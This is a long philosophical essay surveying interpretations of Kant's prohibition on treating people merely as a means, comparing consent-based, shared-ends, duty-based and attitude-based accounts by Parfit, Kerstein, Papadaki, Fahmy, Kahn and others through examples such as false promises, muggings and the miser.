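### Respect for humanity

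Some philosophers define mere use in terms of reasons to consent. *The Prohibition of instrumentalization* rejects Parfit's account and proposes that we use someone merely as a means when she has no reason to agree to what we do with her. Taken literally, this protects people even less than the Consent Principle does, because even a weak reason to agree is enough to rule out mere use. White has some reason to agree, since five people will live if she dies. So does a man whose wallet a thief steals to buy medicine for a sick child. Neither would count as used merely as a means.

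Other versions stay closer to Kant by limiting the reasons that count. Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, wants an account that supports Kant's conclusion that others treat the prostitute and the servile person merely as means. She argues that existing accounts based on possible consent or shared ends do not support it. A servile person may know exactly what others are doing to him and be free to stop them, yet still let them do it.

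As Kleingeld reports, Papadaki understands rational consent in terms of an end that reason compels everyone to have, which is respecting humanity. A man who agrees to be humiliated does not respect his own humanity, so he can't rationally agree to it, however willing he is and however much he gets in return. Parfit would ask whether the man has sufficient reasons to put up with the humiliation, and a large enough sum might provide them.

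Papadaki also sets a higher standard than Parfit for overriding a refusal. As Kleingeld summarizes Papadaki's view, you do not use someone merely as a means if she *ought* to consent to your use of her. White could rationally jump, but few people think she has a duty to, so the bystander can't defend himself by saying she ought to have agreed.

But this condition covers very few ordinary dealings. A woman who has advertised a bicycle has no duty to sell it to you, but you don't use her merely as a means by buying it. So a defender of this version needs another test for uses that a person may either accept or refuse, and the natural one is whether the person actually agrees. A reading that combined the two tests would allow the sale of the bicycle and forbid the killing on the bridge, but actual consent would decide both cases.

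Blöser thinks that consent has moral force when it expresses a person's rational nature. In a passage Kleingeld quotes, she says that we use people merely as means if they could not consent on the basis of their "intellectual selves". She draws on Kant's distinction between the phenomenal self, which is the person as she appears in experience, and the noumenal self, which is the person as she is in herself. Blöser says that the phenomenal self may consent to something the noumenal self disagrees with. Kleingeld replies that this is hard to reconcile with Kant's theory, on which the phenomenal self is the way the noumenal self appears, not a separate party that could disagree with it.

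Blöser could probably drop the two selves and keep her main point, which is that the formula protects people's humanity and not the ends they choose because of their desires. This point lets her say that the agreement of a sweatshop worker, or of the dictator's volunteer, doesn't settle whether others may use them. But the same reasoning seems to apply to refusal. Suppose a painter wants his neighbour to sit for a portrait, and she refuses only because she would rather work in her garden. He obviously may not make her sit, even though her refusal comes from a desire. The capacity to set ends is part of what Kant means by humanity, and people use it when they decide how to spend a Sunday. It is hard to see how someone could respect that capacity while ignoring most of the decisions people make with it.

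Sensen defends an account of possible consent as part of a moral theory based on human needs. According to Kleingeld, he thinks people are justified in using others merely as means, for instance by taking their property against their will, when this is necessary to save lives or serve other basic needs. Suppose a hiker in a blizzard breaks into an empty hut and burns the owner's chairs to keep from freezing, despite a sign telling everyone to stay out. On Sensen's view, she may do this even if she uses the owner merely as a means. Blöser holds that using people merely as means is always wrong, so to excuse the hiker she would have to say that the owner could rationally consent to losing his chairs and that the hiker therefore doesn't use him merely as a means. This answer keeps Kant's claim that the prohibition has no exceptions, but it disregards the owner's actual refusal.

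### Stealing from a miser

The first of Kleingeld's two challenges to Blöser and Sensen is about the text. They rely on passages where Kant says that someone could not possibly consent. But people who could not consent also do not consent, so these passages fit her actual consent reading equally well. She adds that defenders of possible or rational consent have to explain why Kant insists on actual consent in so many places, such as his discussion of servants.

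The best explanation is that actual consent can matter because of what people could rationally agree to. A cook may have excellent reasons to work in a certain kitchen without having sufficient reasons to accept an arrangement that lets employers put people to work without asking, whenever the employers judge that the job would suit them. He would want to decide for himself, so he would want a contract. A rational consent reading could therefore lead to Kant's rules about contracts. Papadaki's version also fits what Kant says about servile people, who agree to how others use them. This makes the evidence less one-sided, though it doesn't show that Kant was thinking of rational consent when he wrote about the false promise.

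Kleingeld's second challenge is that strict duties would disappear. A rich miser who refuses to give anything away has a duty to help people in need, so it seems he could rationally consent to your taking some of his money and giving it to them, even though he strongly objects. On Blöser's view you would then not be using him merely as a means, and on Sensen's view you would be justified as long as the money served basic needs. But on both views you would probably act wrongly if you stole just to make yourself richer from a good Kantian who spends her money on worthy causes. Whether you may steal would depend on what you and your victim would each do with the money. Kleingeld finds this hard to reconcile with what Kant says about stealing, and she thinks the same problem arises for other strict duties.

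One reply is that the duty to help others leaves the miser some latitude, so he has no duty to give this particular money to the people you have chosen. That is a good answer if the test is whether he *ought* to agree, but not if the test is whether he *could* rationally agree, because he could rationally choose the same people as you. The reply does not help much on either test if a child is starving outside his door and nobody else is near, since he then has little latitude.

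A better reply distinguishes giving money from losing it to a thief. The miser's duty is to help people, and he doesn't do that when you empty his safe. He may have decisive reasons to give and still have decisive reasons not to let others take his money whenever they think he gives too little. If he agreed to that in advance, he would have to trust every thief's opinion about how much he can spare and who needs it most. He would do better to agree to a tax, and Parfit notes that most of us would vote for a system that forces everyone to pay taxes. Kleingeld likewise holds that a just state should have a public welfare system, so that people who can't meet their own needs don't depend on charity or on what she calls "moral vigilantism".

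This gives the rational consent reading a strong rule against stealing, but one with exceptions. Suppose there is no working state, and a loaf from the miser's full pantry would keep the starving child alive. People would have sufficient reasons to agree in advance that others may take food in such a case, partly because they might need to do the same one day. Kleingeld's account forbids taking the loaf, even though morality requires someone to feed the child, and Kant may well have agreed with her. Many people would still take the loaf, and if they are right to, allowing exceptions counts against rational consent as an interpretation of Kant but not as a view about what we may do.

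### People who cannot answer and bargains that do not justify

The rational consent reading works best in cases where nobody can ask for the person's consent. The collapsed jogger has excellent reasons to accept resuscitation, so the reading can permit it without an exception for emergencies or a theory of when one may presume consent. Likewise, the woman whose life you save by lying to her about a murderer has excellent reasons to accept the lie. Parfit adds that she would consent if she could, and he calls your inability to ask her first a "merely technical problem". If people could erase particular memories, she could agree to the lie and then forget the conversation.

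Rational consent can also explain why some agreements do not justify what people agree to. Kleingeld's appeal to genuine consent had trouble distinguishing a seller who charges the usual price for water in an emergency from one who charges fifty times as much, because their customers are equally desperate. The two cases differ when we consider consent in the act-affecting sense. If a thirsty man could decide what the seller does, he would have sufficient reasons to let her charge the usual price, since she has to make a living. He would have no good reason to let her charge fifty times as much, unless she badly needed the money.

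This works only if charging less is among the options. If the man had to choose between paying fifty times the usual price and going without water, he could rationally pay, and the seller would not violate the principle. Parfit's defenders therefore have to say which of the seller's possible actions count as options. They have the same problem with the mother who agrees to become a rich man's slave so that he will pay for her children's schools. She might have sufficient reasons to accept if the alternative is that he does nothing, but not if it is that he pays the fees and asks for nothing in return. Papadaki can condemn the bargain without settling which alternatives count, if nobody can agree to be a slave while respecting her own humanity.

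Parfit concedes that some people will find his Consent Principle too paternalistic when an act affects only one person, because they think we should treat her as she chooses even if her choice is irrational. Suppose that the jogger is a healthy woman of thirty and that the passer-by finds a card in her pocket refusing resuscitation, which she signed because a fortune-teller told her that people who come back from the dead bring bad luck. She still has excellent reasons to go on living, so the principle gives him no reason to stop trying to revive her. If he ought to stop, it is because she has a right to decide such things for herself, even if she decides badly.

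## Shared-ends readings

The woman with the card in her pocket doesn't want to be resuscitated, but Parfit's principle depends only on what she has reason to want. Shared-ends readings start from what the person being used is actually trying to achieve. They draw on the last part of Kant's remark about the lender, that he cannot contain in himself "the end of this action". On these readings, an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot share the end for which the agent uses her.

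Kerstein suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that two people share an end when both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. Kleingeld explains that in an honest loan, the lender temporarily adopts the borrower's end of having the money. But most people who serve our ends don't share them. A bus driver, for example, isn't trying to get a passenger to her aunt's birthday lunch and doesn't know about it. If people actually had to share our ends, we could hardly take a bus without treating the driver merely as a means. The test in these readings is therefore whether the other person *can* share the end, and the readings differ on what would make this impossible.

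### Which end the person must be able to share

People often pursue one end for the sake of another. Kerstein gives the example of a woman who uses another person to become a better violinist, so that she can earn a living in an orchestra and put her little sisters through college. Becoming a better violinist is her proximate end, the one she aims to bring about directly by using the person. Sending her sisters to college is her ultimate end. The two can coincide, as when someone uses another person simply to avoid pain.

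The test has to be about proximate ends because ultimate ends are too easy to share. The lender, for example, would also like a cure for cancer. Similarly, the surgeon wants her five patients to live, and the healthy man whose organs she takes may want that too, but he presumably can't share her proximate end of getting his heart and lungs.

Whether someone can share an agent's proximate end can depend on how we describe that end. A lender can share the end of getting money to the borrower, since he is handing it over himself. To conclude that he can't share the borrower's end, we have to include in it that the money will never be repaid, which is fair because the borrower plans this from the start. But if we described a mugger's end as taking a woman's money against her will, she would be unable to share it by definition, and we would learn nothing new from the test. Kerstein instead describes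 the mugger's end as getting a hundred dollars.

### Logical impossibility

On one interpretation, which Kerstein draws from Hill, it is logically impossible for the lender to share the borrower's end. Someone who lends money, unlike someone who gives it away, believes he will get it back. If he too had the end that the borrower never repay him, he wouldn't be making a loan.

This interpretation has trouble with the mugging. Suppose the passer-by has been meaning to give this very man a hundred dollars. She doesn't recognise him when he points a gun at her, and she hands over the money out of fear. Even while he robs her, she shares his end, which is that he have the hundred dollars. This is very unlikely, but if it is coherent, then it is logically possible for a victim to share a mugger's end, and a test of logical possibility doesn't condemn the mugging.

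Kerstein thinks that a shared-ends reading may fail to forbid even the false promise. A lender might expect the borrower to repay him and still want her to default, because he wants to see her reputation ruined. In her 2016 reply to Kerstein, Papadaki denies that this is possible, holding that a lender must want and hope to be repaid as well as believe that he will be. But a pawnbroker who lends fifty dollars on a watch worth five hundred has made a loan, even if he hopes that the customer never comes back. Papadaki's answer also wouldn't help with the mugging, since a person needs no particular hopes to hand money to a man with a gun.

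### Being prevented from choosing

On Korsgaard's interpretation, by contrast, someone cannot share my end if the way I act prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. Neither the deceived lender nor the passer-by at gunpoint gets this choice. The passer-by lacks it even if they happen to want the mugger to have the money, so Korsgaard's interpretation gives the right answer where the logical one does not.

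In Kerstein's counterexample, some young men are hiking in the Rocky Mountains for the first time. Late in the afternoon they have no water and aren't sure of the way down. They spot another hiker, whom they saw parking near their car that morning, and follow him to safety. They could tell him, but they are embarrassed to need his help, so they make sure he doesn't notice them. They are using his knowledge of the mountain, and by hiding they prevent him from choosing whether to help them. On Korsgaard's interpretation, he cannot share their end, so they use him merely as a means and act wrongly, a conclusion many people would find hard to believe.

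Creeping after a lone stranger at dusk may be wrong because he might well be frightened if he saw his followers, but this objection has little to do with their using him to find the way down. It would be just as strong if they already knew the way and were following him for a bet.

To solve this, Papadaki adds a condition about rights. In her version, a person cannot share an agent's end if the agent's behaviour prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it *and* he has a right not to be prevented from choosing. The hiker presumably has no right to decide who may benefit from seeing which path he takes, whereas the lender has a right to decide who gets his money and on what terms.

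The amendment gives sensible answers in both cases, but we have to know what rights people have before we can apply it. Suppose the man ahead is a professional guide with a party of paying clients, and the young men stay out of sight because they don't want to pay. Whether they use him merely as a means now depends on whether a guide is entitled to charge people who trail behind his party, which the amended test can't settle. Kerstein remarks that Korsgaard, and perhaps Kant, may not have meant the account to depend on a theory of rights.

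### Practical irrationality

The third interpretation relies on a principle from the *Groundwork* (4:413–418) that Hill calls "the hypothetical imperative". It requires anyone who wills an end either to will the necessary means in his power or to give up the end. Willing an end means setting it and trying to achieve it, not just wishing for it. Kerstein imagines a man who wills to buy a house now and knows that he needs his savings for the down payment. If he also wills to give those savings to his niece, he is setting out to defeat his own plan, which is irrational. He can correct this by keeping the money or by giving up his plan to buy a house now.

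A lender who tried to prevent his own repayment would usually be irrational in the same way, because he needs the money for rent and groceries, or at least wants it back. On this interpretation, a person cannot share an agent's end if he has an end of his own that he could not pursue together with the agent's without violating the hypothetical imperative, and that he would be unwilling to give up even if he knew the likely results of the agent's success.

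The second condition is needed because the hypothetical imperative never forbids anyone to give up an end. Suppose the surgeon's healthy victim wants to attend his daughter's wedding. He can't rationally pursue both this and the surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs. If he would still want to go to the wedding after learning that his organs would save other people, he can't share the surgeon's end.

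Kerstein's test protects people much better than Parfit's principle does. Parfit's principle permits the bystander to drop White through the trapdoor even while she begs him not to. Kerstein's test depends on what she would in fact be willing to give up. If she is begging for her life, she isn't willing to give up the plans she needs it for, so she can't share the bystander's end of stopping the train with her body.

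However, the second condition depends on predicting what the person would be willing to do, as hypothetical consent does. If the surgeon's patient is an altruist who would have given up the wedding and his life had she asked him, then he can share her end, and the test doesn't classify taking his organs without asking as wrongful use. Kerstein's defenders can rightly say that the test gives only a sufficient condition for wrongful use, so her act may be wrong on other grounds. But an account of using people merely as means should cover a surgeon who kills a sleeping man for his organs because she is sure he would have agreed.

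Kerstein's own objection, in *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), is about competition. Papadaki's reply to the article has the same title. In Kerstein's example of a tennis tournament, you use your opponent, because you are trying to win first place by defeating him. He can't share this end, since he would be willing his own defeat, and he won't give up his hope of winning just because he knows that you might win instead. On the shared-ends reading, you therefore use him merely as a means, even if you keep to all the rules. This can't be right if both of you entered the tournament freely.

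Even if the players could share an end, such as having a good match, they may not care about it, and each is also trying to win. The objection doesn't apply to every kind of rivalry, because we often compete with people without using them. A job applicant would be happiest if nobody else applied, so the other applicants are like the spectator in the usher's way, whereas a tennis champion needs people to beat.

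### The hybrid account

The surprise party is a problem for the possible consent test but not for the shared-ends test. The husband's sister-in-law can't refuse her part in the plan, because she doesn't know about it. But his end in using her is to keep his wife from becoming suspicious, and the sister-in-law can share this end without giving up any of her own. If she knew she was bad at keeping secrets, she might ask him to lie to her. The answer would change if she were sure that his wife hated surprises and wanted to warn his wife. Then his end would conflict with hers, and it seems worse to trick someone into helping with a plan she would oppose.

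Kerstein finds the same pattern in another version of Parfit's life-saving lie. You tell an innocent witness something false so that she will repeat it to Brown, the criminal, who will kill her if he doesn't believe it. She couldn't lie to him convincingly, so you can't tell her the truth and ask for her help. She has no chance to refuse, but she can certainly share your end of getting Brown to believe the lie. Kerstein suggests this may be why it seems implausible that you use her merely as a means.

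The tennis match gives the opposite results. Your opponent can't share your end, but he can stop you from using him by withdrawing from the tournament. The possible consent test therefore wrongly rules out the surprise party, and the end-sharing test wrongly rules out the tennis match, but neither case fails both tests. On Kerstein's hybrid account, which combines the two, an agent who uses another person treats him merely as a means if it is reasonable for her to believe neither that he can consent to her use of him nor that he can share her end in using him.

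The false promise and the mugging are still wrong on the hybrid account, because both fail the possible consent test, neither victim can ordinarily share the wrongdoer's end, and the wrongdoers have no reason to think otherwise. Since the account refers to reasonable belief, the mugging is wrong even if the passer-by had been meaning to give the mugger a hundred dollars, because the mugger has no reason to suspect this.

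The account also avoids condemning several innocent uses. The jogger can't consent to resuscitation, but she can share the end of getting her heart beating again, unless she has some end that her survival would defeat. The man on the mountain can share the young men's end of getting down safely, since he gives up nothing by sharing it. The passenger in the hypnotised driver's cab reasonably believes that the driver could turn him down. So the hybrid account includes the agent's point of view, which Kahn complained that Kerstein had ignored in the cab case, and it does so without reference to maxims.

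However, the hybrid account does not cover harmful bargains that the person being used can refuse. The mother who agrees to become a rich man's slave in return for her children's school fees could prevent the arrangement by saying no, so the account does not rule it out, no matter how degrading the work is. It also does not cover quietly using another person's belongings in a way that frustrates none of her ends, such as borrowing an easygoing neighbour's ladder while she is at work. Kerstein presents the account as a sufficient condition only, so these gaps don't refute it. But they are large, and people who say "you just used me" are often complaining about cases that fall into them.

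### Using an attacker

The hybrid account also seems to condemn an apparently innocent act of self-defense. In another of Kerstein's examples, two muggers attack a man, and he escapes by shoving one of them into the other. He uses the mugger he shoves, who can't prevent this by objecting and can't share the victim's end of escaping while trying to rob him. On the hybrid account, then, the victim seems to use the mugger merely as a means.

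One remedy, which Kerstein mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to exempt anyone who uses a person to prevent somebody from being used merely as a means. As it stands, this exemption is too wide. It would also cover the victim if he threw a passing stranger at the muggers to prevent himself from being used merely as a means.

The reinforced version of the hybrid account in Kerstein's 2009 article has a more careful condition on why the other person can't share the agent's end. The reason must be that the other person is using someone in pursuit of an end, has done so, or is about to. It must also be reasonable for him to believe neither that his victim can consent to this use nor that she can share his end. The mugger meets this condition, because the robbery is what prevents him from sharing the victim's end of escaping. The stranger doesn't meet it, because he isn't using anyone. The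 long wording also avoids circularity, since a condition that said the mugger was using someone "merely as a means" would rely on the idea that the account is supposed to explain.

The condition fits an attack in progress better than what happens afterwards. Suppose the police find the mugger a week later and pressure him to identify his partner, who is his brother. He can't share their end of catching the partner because he wants to keep his brother out of prison. An innocent relative might want exactly the same thing, so it would be a stretch to say that the mugger can't share the end *because* he robbed somebody. Either the condition must cover ends that a person has for ordinary reasons, or the police need another justification for treating him differently from an innocent witness.

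### The servile person

Papadaki objects that accounts like Kerstein's allow too much when the person being used doesn't stand up for himself. A man might let a richer friend mock him in front of dinner guests because he badly wants to be invited back. He understands what is happening, and the friend would stop if he asked. The friend's fun doesn't defeat any end he is pursuing, and if it did, he would probably give up that end. The friend's treatment of him passes both parts of the hybrid test, but Kant says others value a servile person merely as a means.

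Papadaki argues that he nevertheless cannot share the end of being degraded, because it conflicts with the end of respecting humanity. On Kerstein's test, a person whose ends conflict with the agent's can remove the conflict by giving up his own, as the man with the savings could give up the house. But Papadaki holds that nobody is free to give up the end of respecting humanity.

This explains why his willingness doesn't settle the matter. It also makes the test much harder to apply, because we have to know which treatment is incompatible with respecting someone's humanity. A clown who takes custard pies in the face for a living also lets people laugh at him, and it would be odd to say that he can't rationally share the audience's end. Presumably the difference is that the clown doesn't think he matters less than the people laughing. That is a reasonable view of what respect requires, but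 we can't work it out from the hypothetical imperative. Here too, the result depends on how we describe the end. The rich friend might say that he only wants to amuse his guests, an end the servile man can share without losing self-respect. Papadaki has to say that the mockery is part of the friend's end, and not merely how he achieves it.

### Whether the tests depend on rights

Kerstein tries to define wrongful use in nonmoral terms. To apply his hybrid account, we have to know what people are able to refuse, what ends they have and what it is reasonable to believe about them, but we don't first have to know what they are owed. He sees this as an advantage because the implications of such an account are often easier to work out than those of a disputed idea like dignity.

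A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of *How to Treat Persons*, the book in which Kerstein develops his theory, objects that this is the wrong way to build a Kantian theory, because people cannot intelligently apply moral principles of this middling generality unless the principles have moral content. The reviewer also complains that some of Kerstein's principles run to several sentences, which makes them hard to learn and to use in making decisions. This second complaint seems fair about the reinforced hybrid account, which few people could apply in an emergency such as a mugging. But a definition can be correct even if it is hard to use, and to support the first complaint, the reviewer would need a case in which the lack of moral content leads to a mistake.

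Competition outside games may provide a counterexample. A woman who wants to open a café can't afford to study the local market, so she finds out where an experienced rival has just signed a lease and rents the shop next door. If the young men use the hiker's knowledge of the mountain, she uses her rival's knowledge of the town. He can't stop her by objecting. Unlike the tennis player, he never agreed to a contest with her, and he can't share her end of winning the customers he was counting on. On the hybrid account, she therefore uses him merely as a means. Kerstein thinks other considerations can outweigh the wrong of using someone this way, but the woman doesn't seem to have committed a wrong that needs to be outweighed.

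The obvious defence of her is that her rival has no right to those customers, or to be the only person who profits from his good judgment. Papadaki's amendment to Korsgaard's account would let us say this. Kerstein could add a similar condition to the hybrid account, but he would then have to know what people are entitled to before he could say who is using whom merely as a means. Fahmy openly accepts this kind of dependence and builds her account on the duties people owe each other.

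Rights alone, though, can't settle whether someone has been used merely as a means. Suppose two people each borrow a thousand dollars from the same lender. One never intends to repay him. The other does, but her business fails and she can't. Both leave him without money he has a right to get back, but only the first used him merely as a means. The second borrower's end was to have the money for a while and then return it, and the lender could share that end when he made the loan.

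## Accounts that do not rest on consent

Fahmy can explain the difference between the dishonest borrower and the unlucky one. In her view, someone uses another person merely as a means if and only if she uses him in a way that violates a duty she owes him. The dishonest borrower does this by taking the lender's money without his valid consent. The unlucky borrower also uses the lender, but she violates no duty by taking out an honest loan. She lets him down only later, when she is no longer using him. Consent matters in Fahmy's account because many duties depend on it, but she thinks some do not.

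### Duties that consent can and cannot remove

Fahmy thinks other commentators have read too much into Kant's example of the false promise. It is one example of using a person merely as a means, and it concerns money, which nobody may take without the owner's consent. O'Neill and Kleingeld each turned Kant's explanation of this example into a rule for all cases. Fahmy doubts that either rule would ever condemn an innocent act if it applied only to duties like the borrower's.

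The legal theorist Victor Tadros calls a duty consent-sensitive if the person we owe it to can release us from it by consenting. Most of our duties to leave other people's bodies alone work like this, which is why people can agree to a massage or a boxing match. A duty is consent-insensitive if the other person's consent cannot release us from it.

Fahmy adopts a proposal from Tadros to identify consent-insensitive duties. If it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself as a means to your own end, then it is wrong for me to do it to you as a means to mine, even with your consent. This fits well with Kant's ethics, since Kant thinks that people have duties to themselves that they cannot waive. To work out what people owe themselves, Fahmy draws on Kant's view that persons have dignity, a worth above any price, because they are capable of morality. She asks whether an act would damage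 that capacity, or would deny that the person is above mere things and equal to everyone else.

### Agreeing to be killed or mocked

Killing yourself destroys your capacity for morality. Fahmy concludes that you may not do it for a discretionary end, one that morality leaves you free to pursue or not. Under Tadros's proposal, nobody else may kill you for a discretionary end either, even if you have agreed to it.

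In 2001, a German man named Armin Meiwes killed and ate Bernd Brandes, who had answered his online advertisement for a willing victim. Meiwes had let earlier visitors go when they changed their minds, so he seems to have left Brandes a real chance to refuse. If Brandes's consent was genuine, O'Neill would struggle to say that Meiwes used him merely as a means. Fahmy can say that he did without deciding whether Brandes was competent to consent.

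Her argument is less decisive about an altruist who volunteers for a fatal medical experiment, because saving other people's lives, unlike Meiwes's gratification, is not a discretionary end. Kant leaves open whether a man bitten by a rabid dog did wrong by killing himself before he could go mad and hurt somebody. Fahmy cites this example to show that Kantians need not condemn every assisted suicide. But if people may sometimes give up their lives to protect others, the altruist may not be violating a duty to himself, and Fahmy would need another reason to say that the researcher uses him merely as a means.

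Fahmy's other example is disrespect. Kant says that a person must not forfeit the respect that others owe her, and Fahmy infers that a person cannot release others from that duty. The rich man who mocks his friend in front of dinner guests therefore uses him merely as a means, even though the friend puts up with it to get another invitation.

Limits on how people may treat themselves do not obviously apply to how others may treat them. Kant thinks that getting drunk violates a duty to oneself, and drink does temporarily impair a person's capacity for morality. It seems to follow that a barman who pours a willing customer a sixth brandy for the money uses the customer merely as a means. Some people would accept this, but others would say that the customer violates a duty to himself and the barman helps him do it, which may be wrong but doesn't wrong the customer.

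Fahmy accepts that consent can be effective even when a person should not have given it. If you lend a man your car so that he can deceive someone else, you shouldn't have agreed, but he hasn't stolen the car. But if you agree to become his slave, your agreement gives him no right to use you. She would presumably say that slavery attacks your own dignity and that lending the car doesn't. That distinction is plausible, but it doesn't settle the barman's case.

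Kleingeld could agree that killing a volunteer is wrong, but on the ground that it violates the other half of the formula, the demand to treat humanity as an end. Fahmy replies that the phrase "merely as a means" is supposed to distinguish wrongful use from other failures of respect, such as indifference. She thinks that if a definition leaves out some wrongful uses, it is unclear why we need the category. Her objection to the definition is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether killing the volunteer is permissible.

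### Whether the account is circular

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account like Fahmy's can be no clearer than the moral ideas it relies on. The account may also be circular. Kant presents the Formula of Humanity as the supreme principle of morality, so we should be able to derive our duties from it. But on Fahmy's definition, we have to know our duties before we can tell whether one person is using another merely as a means.

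Fahmy answers that the duties come from the command to treat humanity always as an end, not from the prohibition on treating it merely as a means. On killing, she starts from the worth of the capacity for morality, derives a duty not to destroy it, and only then concludes that the killer uses his victim merely as a means.

She compares this with wrongful coercion, which we also can't identify without knowing what people owe each other. Suppose a man tells a driver that she won't get her car back until she gives him two hundred dollars. She may feel equally trapped whether he stole the car or is a mechanic who has just repaired it for that price, but only the thief is extorting her, because she owes the mechanic the money.

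This answer removes the circularity, but it means the prohibition adds little to practical decisions. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether its students may practise inserting breathing tubes in patients who are under anaesthetic for another procedure. On Kleingeld's account, the hospital must ask the patients first. Fahmy would probably agree, but because of the duty not to interfere with people's bodies without their consent. A hospital that knows about that duty can decide without also knowing that ignoring it would be using the patients merely as means.

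The definition may also be too broad. A woman hires a mason and promises to pay him on Friday, but she forgets and pays him on Monday with an apology. She has used him and broken a duty to him, but saying that she used him merely as a means would be an exaggeration. Fahmy could reply that the woman's use of the mason's labour didn't itself violate the duty. But if the woman had never intended to pay him, Fahmy would surely say that using his labour did violate it. The difference seems to lie in what the woman planned, which Fahmy's definition doesn't mention.

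The account handles the jogger and burglar cases better. Fahmy accepts that the passer-by uses the jogger but holds that he violates no duty to her, since he is fulfilling a duty to help people who can't look after themselves. An officer who arrests a burglar without excessive force is also carrying out the duties of her office. Fahmy specifies that the office must be legitimate, a condition she needs to exclude an officer who returns an escaped slave to his owner, as the law of his country requires.

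### Doing without a criterion

Fahmy replaces the consent test with another definition, but Kahn thinks we should drop it without a replacement. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he argues that *einstimmen* does not mean "consent". He also points to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant derives many duties from the prohibition on using people merely as means. Kahn finds that Kant does this without first asking whether anyone consents. If consent were the criterion, we would expect Kant to apply it in his most detailed discussion of our duties.

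Kleingeld can point to the same book's passages on loans and servants, where Kant does require consent. Kahn's point is strongest for the second half of the book, on duties such as avoiding servility and not ridiculing others. So Kant relies on consent when he discusses contracts and property, but not when he discusses respect. This fits Fahmy's division between duties better than it fits a single consent test, and suggests consent matters more to Kant than Kahn allows.

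Kahn argues separately against Michael Rohlf's version of rational consent, on which people can rationally consent to an action if and only if its maxim could be a universal law. Many Kantians suppose that the Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity forbid the same actions. If so, people could not rationally consent to any action that violates the Formula of Humanity, and on Rohlf's account every such action uses someone merely as a means. But a man who never helps anybody violates the Formula of Humanity without using anyone.

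Rohlf could avoid this result by tying rational consent only to what we can conceive as a universal law. Kant thinks that we cannot conceive of a world in which everybody makes lying promises, because nobody would believe them. He thinks we can conceive of a world in which nobody helps anyone, although we cannot will it. Under this restriction, the man who never helps would not count as using people merely as means. Kahn's argument therefore shows only that Rohlf's account needs a restriction.

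Kahn proposes that we judge directly whether an action uses someone merely as a means, instead of applying a criterion. He thinks this depends on what the action means, so we have to understand the agent's intentions, character, circumstances and culture. Practices such as duelling and child labour have meant different things at different times. He compares this with how the United States Supreme Court interprets the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The court appeals to "evolving standards of decency", and in 2005 it ruled out the death penalty for crimes people committed as juveniles.

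One might object that this leaves everyone to rely on intuition. Kahn replies that applying any principle takes judgment, including a principle about consent. This is true, but a criterion also helps people who disagree know what to look for. Suppose a nineteenth-century mill owner and a reformer disagree about whether the owner uses the children in his mill merely as means. A consent theorist can ask whether the children were free to refuse the work and old enough to understand it. Kahn would have them consider the norms of their time, which may well favour the owner. He says that these norms only *inform* the judgment, so he can still side with the reformer, but he says little about when to set the norms aside.

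### Whether the words add anything

Allen Wood holds the more radical view that the words "merely as a means" add nothing to the formula and that we can't derive any particular duties from them. Kant holds that we treat people permissibly if and only if we treat them as ends, so anyone who always treats people as ends will never break the prohibition on treating them merely as means. *The Permissibility of Deterrence*, which compares Kantian and consequentialist approaches to punishment, similarly concludes that the most plausible statement of the formula doesn't mention treating people merely as a means.

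Kleingeld objects that Wood cannot explain why only two of Kant's four examples involve using a person merely as a means. Wood could answer that the command to treat humanity as an end already covers both actions that conflict with humanity and actions that only fail to harmonise with it. Kant draws this distinction when he discusses neglected talents. It doesn't depend on the idea of use, since contempt conflicts with a person's humanity even when nobody is using her.

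So Wood seems right that the prohibition rules out nothing that the command permits, but stating it can still be useful. If a notice tells drivers to drive safely and never to race, the second instruction forbids nothing that the first allows, but it does identify one way of driving dangerously. The words "merely as a means" can similarly identify one way of acting against humanity, and Fahmy understands them this way.

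### Regarding someone as a tool

Parfit takes the word "merely" literally. On his rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use her and also regard her as a mere tool, so that we ignore her well-being and moral claims and are prepared to treat her in whatever way would best achieve our aims. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses the most effective methods, however much pain they cause, while the other avoids painful methods even when they would work better. Both use the animals, but Parfit thinks only the first uses them merely as means.

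Robert Audi's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also depends on the agent's motives. For Audi, an agent treats someone merely as a means if he acts towards her only because it is useful to him, doesn't care about any other aspect of what he is doing, and is disposed not to start caring. The last condition excludes a commuter who buys a ticket without giving the clerk a thought but would be concerned if the clerk fainted.

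The gangster who buys coffee treats the barista merely as a means by Parfit's definition and, if he is hardened enough, by Audi's as well, because of his attitude. He still acts permissibly when he pays for his coffee, so Parfit concludes that only the attitude is wrong.

One could reply with Kant's distinction between duties of right, which a state may enforce, and duties of virtue, which it can't. The police can make the gangster pay but can't make him respect the barista, so he may comply with every duty of right and still fail in a duty of virtue. This reply explains why the gangster is open to moral criticism, but it doesn't show that he should have done anything other than pay for his coffee.

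Attitude accounts also fail to count many victims as treated merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a false promiser who would never murder the lender's family and would not have lied if the lender were likely to go bankrupt. Because he has some concern for the lender, he doesn't treat the lender merely as a means on these definitions, although Kant plainly thinks that such a borrower does. Parfit accepts similar results. When bandits robbed his mother, they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring, and he denies that they treated her merely as a means.

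Parfit infers that the prohibition, as he understands it, explains very little. A robbery can fall outside it because the robber has a little concern for his victim, even though this makes the robbery no better, and the gangster's complete lack of concern doesn't make it wrong for him to buy coffee. Kahn replies that a principle can be worth having even if it doesn't explain every wrong, and that how an agent regards someone may be part of his maxim. He also objects that Parfit separates the prohibition from the false promise, which Kant uses to illustrate it. This last objection is the most serious if the aim is to interpret Kant.

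Even so, Parfit and Audi describe something people often mean when they say someone used them. A man befriends a colleague to get an introduction to her boss and stops returning her calls once he has it. She would have introduced him anyway, and he didn't owe her his friendship. She is hurt because he cared about her only as a way to meet her boss.

### Ranking an end above a person

Another view also focuses on the agent's values. It holds that an agent treats someone merely as a means if his action implies that his own end is worth more than her humanity, so that he would have to accept this if he thought his reasons through completely. He needn't consciously believe it or think of anyone as a tool. Defenders of this view draw on Kant's distinction between things, which have a price and can be traded for something of equal value, and persons, who have dignity and no equivalent.

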